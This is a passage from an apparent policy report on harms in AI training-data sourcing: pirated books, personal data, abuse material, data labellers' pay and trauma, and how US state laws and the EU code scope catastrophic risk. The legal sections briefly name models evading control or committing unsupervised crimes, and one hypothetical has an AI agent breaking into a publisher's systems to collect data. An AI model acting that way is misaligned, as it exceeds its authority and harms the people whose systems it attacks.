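Website owners can opt out by naming a company's crawler in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their crawlers obey it. But the file applies only to the site that hosts it, so a novelist cannot use it to block crawlers from a shadow library that holds her novel. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and specify whether OpenAI could train on them. OpenAI planned to have the tool ready by 2025 but missed that date.

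Licences benefit owners more, because the company asks first and pays. David Buttle, who founded a publishers' licensing coalition, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral had signed deals with publishers. Most freelance writers and small websites have no such deal, and publishers do not necessarily share the money with the articles' writers. The deals also create a legal risk for the AI companies, since publishers can cite them as evidence of a market for training data.

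Many developers also promise to defend business customers against copyright claims. If a novelist sued a bank for using Claude, Anthropic would generally take on the bank's defence under its commercial terms, which cover claims about Claude's training data. This promise gives the novelist no right to payment and does not commit Anthropic to obtaining books differently.

### The scope test applied to Anthropic and OpenAI

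The table applies the three-part test (whether the developer names the harm, assesses it and must act on the result) to what Anthropic and OpenAI publish outside their frontier safety frameworks. The verdicts are this report's own analysis.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying protected works | Partly: rules for its crawler and duties under the EU code, but no published assessment of its collections | Partly: the same, with licences for some publishers |
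| Use of personal data | Partly: a privacy policy and a way to object, with few details of any assessment | Partly: the same, with filters to reduce personal data |
| Child sexual abuse material in the data | In scope: a commitment to check, remove and report | In scope: the same |

Both companies name copying as a problem and accept some duties. Anthropic has specifically promised that its crawler will follow robots.txt files, so a site owner can point to that promise if the crawler ignores hers. An author who suspects that either company holds a pirated copy of her book has much less to rely on, because neither has published a commitment to search its existing collections for pirated works and report what it finds. A lawsuit settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror files, but that requirement does not cover other collections.

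Personal data is somewhat closer to being covered, because data protection law gives people in Europe a right to object and requires companies to assess high-risk uses. Both companies also let consumers turn off training on their conversations. But a person whose details were scraped from a web page has to find this out and complain before the company must consider her case, and she usually cannot see the assessment it made.

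Child sexual abuse material meets all three parts of the test, although outsiders have little way to check how well either company carries out its commitment. The duty applies to the data itself, regardless of the model's capabilities or later outputs. A company can exclude this material more easily than unlawfully obtained books, because almost everyone agrees that it is illegal and child protection groups maintain lists of file fingerprints that the company can check its data against. No comparable list shows which copies of a novel a company obtained lawfully, so the company would have to record that itself when it collects the data.

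## What harms fall on the people who prepare training data, and how do developers answer for them?

Software can find known abuse images in a dataset, but developers still pay people to read, label and judge much of the material that trains a model. These data workers report low or unpaid wages, trauma from violent and sexual content, insecure contracts and retaliation for complaining. Developers answer for these harms mainly by setting rules for the contractors that hire the workers, but publish little about whether the contractors follow them.

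### What data workers do

Much of the work of preparing a chatbot's training data is writing and grading text. A worker might write a question and a good answer for the model to imitate, or read two of the model's answers and choose the better one. Nieman Lab reports that journalists working for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, draft test questions and grade answers for accuracy and grammar.

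Filtering also depends on workers who read disturbing material so that users see less of it. To build software that recognises descriptions of abuse, a developer needs thousands of examples that someone has read and labelled. The developer can then use the software to clean training data or block a chatbot's answers.

Developers now want more specialists too. On Outlier, cardiologists devise complex heart cases, check reports written by a model and rank its answers, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). AFP (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Grand View Research that the data-labelling market was worth $3.8 billion in 2024 and would exceed $17 billion within five years.

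### From the developer to the worker

Developers rarely employ data workers directly. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published with SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, uses public sources to identify at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of these suppliers, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list is probably incomplete, because developers seldom name their suppliers. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which suppliers had worked on their models.

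Some suppliers are outsourcing firms such as Sama, which employs people at offices in Kenya and Uganda. Others are online platforms such as Outlier and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which treat workers as independent contractors. Many platforms pay by the task, and a worker may earn nothing for a task the client rejects.

Suppose a developer asks a platform for ratings of 10,000 answers by Friday. The developer chooses the answers, the deadline and the price. The platform decides how much of it the worker gets, how long each task should take, and when to close her account. If she earns less than the minimum wage, the developer can say that it does not set her pay, and the platform can say that she is self-employed. Silva reports that Google and Meta have rejected responsibility as employers when data workers took them to court.

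The developers' position is not unreasonable, because a client does not normally set its supplier's wages. But a large client has a lot of influence over what a supplier can afford to pay. Appen, an Australian data company, got about 30% of its revenue from Google when Google announced in 2024 that it was ending their contract. A year earlier, American workers who trained Google's model through Appen had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaining and organising. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing doesn't prove that Google left because of the rise, but workers at other suppliers could reasonably fear that higher pay would lose them a contract.

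### Sama's work for OpenAI

In the best-known case, which predates ChatGPT's release, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of text passages in November 2021, Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled the passages, and OpenAI used the labels to build a detector of such content for ChatGPT.

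Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed much of what he found.

| | Documents and workers | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker could not get individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

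Sama's own lowest figure for the workers' pay was below the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was then $1.52 an hour. The comparison is slightly unfair to Sama, because its figure was after tax and a minimum wage is normally stated before tax. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, which Sama said had to cover buildings, benefits and supervisors as well as the workers' pay.

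All four workers described being mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Four interviews are too few to establish how many of their colleagues suffered similarly. The evidence on wages is stronger because payslips support it.

OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse tasks without penalty. Even if Sama had promised all this, OpenAI could have learned from the workers whether Sama was doing it.

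Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Sama had also begun collecting images for OpenAI in a separate pilot, and OpenAI's labels marked some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and there had been a miscommunication. Most of the text labellers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus of about $70, and others lost their jobs. Stopping harmful work can therefore hurt workers financially unless someone replaces their income.

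Kenyan workers later petitioned for an investigation of such outsourcing. OpenAI acknowledged that the work was challenging and called it immensely valuable, but offered no solution, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*.

### Low pay and unpaid hours

Sama has since stopped text labelling and content moderation to focus on labelling images. Fairwork (2025), a research project led from the University of Oxford, reassessed the company by examining policies, meeting managers and interviewing 32 workers in Kenya and Uganda. It gave Sama 3 out of 10 for basic standards of fair work, down from 5 in its first study in 2023.

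Sama paid reliably and above the legal minimum in both countries. But workers said they could go unpaid for time spent correcting tasks, attending meetings and working to hit targets. Sama changed its overtime policy when Fairwork raised the problem, and Fairwork gave it a point for the change.

In August 2025 Sama also raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings (about $238). That is 47% more than the basic monthly salary of 21,000 shillings that junior workers on the OpenAI project had earned, not adjusted for inflation. Sama says it uses a recognised method to calculate a living wage, but Fairwork found that Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants.

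Sama refused Fairwork access to its offices and did not approve a company-wide survey, so Fairwork recruited workers through unions, other organisations and social media. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and 32 interviews cannot measure how common a problem is among more than 3,000 workers. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork gave Sama credit for promises in 2023 but required evidence of changes in practice in 2025. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 earlier commitments.

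Fairwork (2025) also rated 16 online platforms in its *Cloudwork Ratings*, based partly on a non-representative survey of 776 workers in 100 countries. Several of the platforms sell translation, design or other freelance work, so the table includes only five on which data work is common, with their earlier scores published by the Oxford Internet Institute.

| Platform | Score in 2023 | Score in 2025 |
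|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | 5 |
| Appen | 3 | 3 |
| Remotasks, owned by Scale AI | 1 | 2 |
| Clickworker | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | 0 |

None of the five platforms earned Fairwork's point for ensuring that most workers receive at least their local minimum wage. This is limited evidence of underpayment because Fairwork withholds a point whenever it lacks proof. It also considers the minimum wage only if a platform has first shown that it pays on time for all completed work, and of the five, only Prolific and Clickworker had shown that.

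Scale AI told SOMO that Fairwork's assessment was too subjective and that its own safeguards keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. Appen said it had since introduced rates that meet this standard. However, Silva cites a 2025 investigation in which Filipino workers who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale reported earning less than the legal minimum. The companies could largely resolve this dispute by publishing what workers earn per hour, counting time spent on rejected tasks and training.

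Unpaid time can reduce a worker's actual hourly pay well below a good advertised rate. A worker who earns $25 an hour for 30 hours but first has to complete 10 hours of unpaid training receives $750 for 40 hours, or $18.75 an hour. In a proposed class action in May 2025, Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II alleged that the data company Surge AI required unpaid training and docked pay when workers exceeded nearly impossible time limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025).

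The same law firm had sued Scale AI the previous December on behalf of Steve McKinney, who said that Outlier promised him $25 an hour but paid him a fraction of that. Both cases depend on whether the workers are legally employees. California law treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A data-labelling company may find the second condition especially hard to meet, since labelling data is its business.

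Scale and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying that they had broken the law. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a firm that represents employees. Lawyers may take up to about $4.2 million, which would leave roughly $8.3 million before other costs. The court gave preliminary approval, but Infobae reported that the judge had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026.

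Public enforcement has been weaker. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, the same day another worker sued the company over wages.

### Do expert workers fare better?

Some data work now pays very well, as the industry can fairly point out. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour.

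But these rates are a poor guide to what other workers earn. Julián Posada, a Yale researcher whose essay Infobae summarizes, found that Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour to American doctors, $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Some difference in pay is expected because the tasks differ. All three figures are maximums, not averages of what workers received.

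Well-qualified workers can also lose income suddenly. A designer who labelled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until her project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of people competing for the work.

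Professionals have started to sue too. In *White v. Mercor*, in Texas, lawyers, doctors and engineers say that Mercor set their rates, controlled their hours and watched their screens while classifying them as contractors. Mercor asked the court to send the claims to individual arbitration. The court ruled on that request on 12 November 2026 but had not published its ruling by 16 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among Mercor's clients but are not parties to the case. In July, a proposed class action in California made a similar claim on behalf of thousands of college students (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*).

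### Psychological injury

The human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 people in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), one of the larger recent studies of injury among data workers. The study reported cases of post-traumatic stress disorder and substance dependency, and some workers also described suicidal thoughts, insomnia and exhaustion. Some said they had to respond to 1,000 images a day, which would leave 36 seconds for each in a ten-hour shift.

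The study shows that serious injuries occur but not how often. Equidem did not compare the workers with similar people in other jobs, so it cannot say how much of their illness the work caused. It also mixed data labellers with content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, Equidem's summary of the research, reports that 42 of the 113 workers worked for firms that Meta had subcontracted.

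Content moderation may cause the same kind of trauma as data labelling, but that trauma counts as a data-sourcing harm only if a company uses the moderation results to train a model. The well-known Kenyan lawsuits against Meta, Sama and other outsourcing firms concern moderation, which Sama stopped doing in March 2023. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026), based on interviews with eleven people, also covers moderators and other safety staff at a social media company. This evidence helps show how repeated exposure to disturbing material can affect people, but not how many data workers AI developers expose to similar material.

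The Kenyan cases could still affect AI developers if the courts hold a client responsible for its contractor's workers. In late 2025 Kenya's parliament was considering a bill that could limit the outsourcing firms' liability, and 35 workers had challenged it in court.

In a January 2025 lawsuit more directly about AI training, contractors for Scale AI alleged that they had to work with graphic and distressing material and developed post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Some said Outlier assigned them to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. Scale's $12.5 million settlement covers unpaid wages and expenses and does not resolve whether the work injured them.

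Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* records how the companies responded to Equidem. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence to support the claims. Meta said it requires contractors to provide trained practitioners on site at all hours, and Remotasks pointed to an anonymous hotline. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not reply.

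Counselling may help, but only if workers have time to use it. Sama's workers told Fairwork that wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours. Sama now counts the sessions as working time. It has also extended its policy on workplace illness to mental health conditions caused by work, which could help workers who become ill despite the counselling.

### Insecure contracts, secrecy and retaliation

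Sama gives no permanent contracts, even to people who have worked there for years. Between fixed-term contracts, it may leave workers on "the bench", where they wait without wages or benefits, hoping for another contract. Some workers told Fairwork that fear of the bench made them work longer hours and kept them from raising problems. Sama has adopted a policy that allows staff to join a union, and it has promised to keep complaints separate from decisions about renewal. But one worker said free speech existed only on paper, and Sama had not recognised any independent workers' body.

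Platform workers can lose their income suddenly. Outlier's terms allow it to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. When Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, Scale AI first said it had given three weeks' warning, then admitted that the Kenyan workers never received it.

Some workers link their dismissal to speaking out. In September 2025, media reported that workers at GlobalLogic who had improved Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. In January 2026, staff at Covalen in Dublin, which provides Meta with services including AI training, went on strike for better pay and union recognition. These cases show that there were disputes, but proving retaliation would require evidence of why a company dismissed a particular person.

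Confidentiality terms make such evidence harder to gather, since workers may fear legal action if they describe their conditions. Some also don't know which developer will use their work. Mercor did not tell its workers whose AI they were training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Workers who don't know who the developer is cannot easily complain to it or find out whether its rules for suppliers protect them.

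Platforms may also collect detailed data about their workers. In October 2026 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in four European countries. CNA's *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that the complaints allege up to 19 trackers follow people on Outlier and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Clubic's *Des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte pour violation des règles* adds that workers have 20 minutes for a task and that their rate of $20 an hour halves if they take longer.

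According to interviews by the research group DiPLab, Outlier has also offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows about seven minutes per task for someone who works the full 24 hours without sleep. The regulators have not yet decided whether Scale broke the law.

### What developers require of their suppliers

The Partnership on AI, a coalition whose members include OpenAI, published voluntary guidelines on preparing training data in 2022. It advises developers to pay above the local living wage, run a pilot before starting a project, choose suitable workers, test the instructions, and keep in regular contact with the workers. A pilot could show that a task takes 15 minutes when the developer has budgeted for five.

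Google DeepMind helped to develop these rules and published an account of applying them in November 2022. Its legal, security, ethics and research teams commented on draft policies, which the company then tried on a few projects before extending them to the rest of its work. DeepMind reported that this made approvals more efficient and improved the workers' experience. The account is useful evidence that a large developer can adopt such rules without great disruption, though it comes from the developer, not the workers.

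Other companies rely on similar internal rules or on supplier codes. Google has adopted guidelines for sourcing data work ethically. Amazon told SOMO that its Supply Chain Standards require all suppliers to keep workers safe and treat them with dignity. Microsoft assessed human rights in its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks. Anthropic says in its system cards that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe practices, and that its contracts with them set standards for workers' wellbeing. The cards do not include those standards, so workers cannot use them to find out what they are entitled to.

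Suppliers have their own codes, such as Appen's Crowd Code of Ethics, which covers fair pay, wellbeing and privacy (Appen, 2025). Appen says it does not tolerate forced labour, but Kenyan labellers have accused it of modern slavery. Appen used login records to dispute parts of their account, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations against AI company Appen*. Large companies doing business in Britain must publish yearly statements about modern slavery in their supply chains. The statements cover forced labour and trafficking, so a company can complete one without disclosing what its data workers earn.

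Outsiders can rarely check whether these rules work, because they don't know which suppliers a developer uses or on what terms. Silva found that Amazon screens the data companies it recommends to cloud customers for cybersecurity and confidentiality agreements, but found no indication that it screens them for working conditions. Fairwork offers developers a certification that includes interviews with workers and a follow-up audit after one or two years. The certification would protect workers better than letting suppliers check their own compliance with a code, but developers do not have to take part.

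Developers can stop using a supplier. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor in 2026 after hackers stole data. Google cut ties with Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it, reportedly to keep Google's plans from a competitor. Neither acted because of how the supplier treated its workers, and in the dispute over abusive images, the contractor Sama, not OpenAI, ended the work.

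Under the three-part test, harms to data workers are only partly in scope. Several developers name these harms, and Microsoft and DeepMind have done some assessment. A supplier code may let a developer end a contract with a supplier that breaks the rules, but that right does not oblige the developer to compensate an injured worker or to withhold a model until the people who prepared its data have been paid.

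## What scope does the law require?

Lawmakers have mostly created separate duties for harms from obtaining data instead of adding those harms to safety frameworks. Three American states require the largest developers to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk, which all three define by what a model does. The European Union's AI Act regulates both copying and the dangers of powerful models, but under different articles. The main international standards on labour and human rights cover data work, but they do not directly bind developers.

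### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers of such models whose annual revenue is above $500 million.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a harm that meets three conditions:

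- *Size*: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or there is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.
- *Single incident*: the harm comes from one incident.
- *Model conduct*: in that incident, a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

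The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harms to which the model did not materially contribute.

California's size threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that killed 60 people would count under California's law but not under OpenAI's voluntary policy. However, the law's other two conditions exclude many harms. If 10,000 criminals each used a model to steal $200,000, the $2 billion in losses would not count, because they would come from thousands of incidents and people would have directed the thefts.

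California law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to serious incidents. The state doesn't set the thresholds itself, so each company largely decides what it must do when a test goes badly. The framework doesn't have to cover how the company obtained its training data.

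The legislature's findings help explain this. Lawmakers observed that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice but did not all report consistently. They therefore required reporting on a subject the companies had chosen.

The law's yearly review is unlikely to widen the list of harms. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it need not review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

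### How OpenAI and Anthropic restate the definition

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the threshold as more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident, omitting the serious injuries that California's law also counts. An attack that killed two people and seriously injured 80 would meet the statutory threshold but not OpenAI's version. The difference may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI presents the figures as examples of severe harm and the statute applies regardless of the company's wording.

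OpenAI's description of loss of control follows the statute more closely, and includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The announcement listed cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the list. The framework covers more dangers than Anthropic's better-known, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyber attacks, nuclear weapons or manipulation.

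OpenAI's documents differ in a similar way. The company dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 but includes harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators. The EU's code mentions manipulation and SB 53 does not, so the code is probably why both companies' compliance frameworks cover it. The law has therefore widened what these companies cover, but only to another harm from a model's output. OpenAI's coverage is also thin. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no detailed capability tiers for it, and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

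Both companies keep the voluntary policy separate from the compliance document. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says the newer document applies it to specific legal duties. This separation lets a company promise more in its voluntary policy than it could safely promise in a document the state can enforce. It also gives the company a reason to keep the enforceable document short. But California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either document, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

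### Would the $1.5 billion book settlement count?

Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books might at first seem to meet California's definition because the sum exceeds $1 billion, the definition mentions development, and "property" in SB 53 includes intangible property, which would ordinarily cover a copyright. The analysis below is this report's own reading of the statute, not a court's.

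The size of the settlement doesn't show how much the copyright owners lost, because American law allows large awards for each infringed work even if the owner lost little. The parties settled at about $3,000 per work. If Anthropic could have bought each of the 482,000 works for $25, the lost sales would come to about $12 million. Lost licence fees might be much higher, but the settlement did not establish their amount. Anthropic could also argue that authors who still own their copyrights have not lost any property.

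Anthropic could also deny that downloading two of the pirated collections was part of developing a frontier model, since it says it trained no commercially released model on them. And the copying is hard to describe as a single incident, because Anthropic took the books from several shadow libraries.

Anthropic's copying of books falls outside the law because it does not meet the condition on model conduct. Anthropic's staff obtained the books, and no frontier model helped with a weapon, escaped control or committed an unsupervised crime. The copying would fail this condition even if it had cost authors $100 billion. Psychological injuries to data workers would also fail it, even if more than 50 people were seriously hurt.

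The answer could change if a model collected the training data. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent broke into a publisher's computers to find training material and caused $2 billion of damage. That would be a cyberattack by a frontier model, and it could well count. An agent that downloaded files from a public shadow library would be a harder case, because infringing a copyright is not necessarily theft. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a federal law on transporting stolen goods did not cover bootleg recordings merely because they infringed copyright.

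### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same definition as California. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The amended definition has the same thresholds, single-incident rule and kinds of model conduct as California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

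| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
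| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

All three states also treat intangible property as property, so the settlement would fail in New York and Illinois for the same reason as in California. The laws differ mainly in how strictly they hold a company to its framework. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first reporting failure and up to $3 million for later ones. It also gives its regulator broad power to write rules to implement the law, a power California's agency lacks.

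Illinois has the strongest outside check. It is the first state to require an independent audit of large developers every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from tying payment to the result. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the audit checks compliance with the duties on frameworks and transparency, so an auditor could examine how a company tested whether its model would help with weapons and would ordinarily have no reason to ask for records of which books the company downloaded.

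State legislatures, like the companies, address catastrophes and everyday harms in separate documents. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most other state AI laws and bills, which concern bias, discrimination or decisions about consumers.

Federal action may displace some of these laws. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a minimally burdensome national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress displace state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and then only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risk. Under this proposal, other state claims would survive, so a data worker in California could still sue for unpaid wages, but the federal safety regime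 would not protect her.

### Copyright and safety in the European code

The EU AI Act regulates how developers obtain data more directly than the American frontier laws do. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, but only for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which is one-tenth of the American states' threshold.

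A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Bristows' *Drafting a copyright policy for the EU AI Act* describes the code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission has approved the code as adequate for showing compliance, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

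The copyright chapter has five measures. A company that signs it must:

1. write and carry out a copyright policy, in a single document, and make particular people responsible for it;
2. avoid circumventing paywalls and similar barriers when crawling the web, and exclude websites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently on a commercial scale;
3. obey robots.txt and other recognised ways for owners to opt out;
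4. reduce the risk that its models produce infringing outputs;
5. give copyright owners a contact point and handle their complaints.

The fourth measure covers a harm from outputs. The second and third cover harms from obtaining data and bind the developer whatever its model can do, which goes further than anything in the frontier safety frameworks. A company that crawled a website on the list of piracy sites would break its commitment even if it never trained a model on the files.

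The second measure has a significant gap. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission* summarizes it as a promise to use only lawfully accessible material and no pirated content, but the wording reproduced by the Future of Life Institute covers only companies that use web crawlers or have others crawl on their behalf. A company that obtained a shadow library through BitTorrent, or bought a dataset from a broker, could argue that the measure did not apply. An earlier draft asked companies to obtain information about protected material they had not crawled themselves, but the final version does not include that measure. The Act still requires the company to have a policy for complying with copyright law as a whole.

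The measures are also forward-looking and do not require a company to search for pirated works in collections it already holds. Under the three-part test, the chapter names unlawful copying and requires some action, but imposes only a weak duty to assess.

### The four systemic risks and the wider list

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies identify these risks in two ways, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) sets out in a comparison of their frameworks. One is to assess four risks that the code specifies:

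- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The code also directs companies to follow a structured process to look for further risks, including risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include discrimination, damage to the environment, and loss of privacy. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on this chapter, which likewise has four main categories and a place for wider harms, such as harms to fundamental rights.

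This second route might seem to cover harms from obtaining data, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, intellectual property and fair working conditions. A company that scrapes patients' posts from a health forum or buys data labels from a contractor that abuses its staff may well affect those rights.

But the AI Act counts a risk to a fundamental right as systemic only if the risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most capable models. A company can scrape the forum without such capabilities. The privacy risk might qualify if a very capable model could combine scattered posts and identify millions of patients, but that would be an output harm.

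The wider list seems to have had little effect so far on the two companies' compliance frameworks. OpenAI's framework covers exactly the four specified risks. Anthropic says its framework covers the same four, with sabotage added to loss of control. Neither company lists discrimination or privacy as a further systemic risk in its framework, although Anthropic says it studies discrimination in other work.

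Companies have also influenced lawmakers. Anthropic wrote, when explaining why it signed the code, that the frameworks the code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. European lawmakers added fundamental rights to the subjects companies must consider, but the code kept the companies' method of looking for risks in what a model can do.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

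OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act.

xAI's choice shows how separate the chapters are. A company can accept the European rules on catastrophic risk and decline the commitments on copying in the same code. It doesn't escape the law by doing so, since Article 53 applies to xAI and Meta whether they sign or not. They have to show in another way that they comply. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* notes that a company that refuses to sign may face closer scrutiny.

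The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, order a company to correct a failure, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

These penalties are much larger than those the American states can impose, but they may not help individual authors much. According to the Act's recitals, the Commission's AI Office should check whether a company has met its duties without assessing its training data work by work. A novelist who believes that a developer copied her book would still have to bring a copyright claim in a national court. The Commission could punish a company for having no real copyright policy, but that would not compensate the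 people whose works it copied.

### Disclosing what went into a model

The EU's second duty on training data is to publish a summary of it, for which the Commission issued a template in July 2025. A developer must describe the main types of source it used, including public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites, users' data and material generated by other models. For scraped material, it must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them, with a lower requirement for small companies. It must also describe how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

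A developer that scraped a million domains would have to list about 100,000 of them. A large newspaper could probably find its site on the list, but a poet with a small personal website probably could not.

California passed a disclosure law, AB 2013, in September 2024, a year before SB 53. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to generative AI systems offered to Californians, including those released as far back as 2022. Unlike SB 53, it has no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it covers many small developers.

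Under AB 2013, a developer must publish a high-level summary of its training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. A developer with a pirated library could disclose that its data includes copyrighted books and that it did not license all of them. It would not have to list the books, stop using them or assess the harm to their authors. The law sets no penalty of its own, although the state might enforce it through its general law on unfair business practices.

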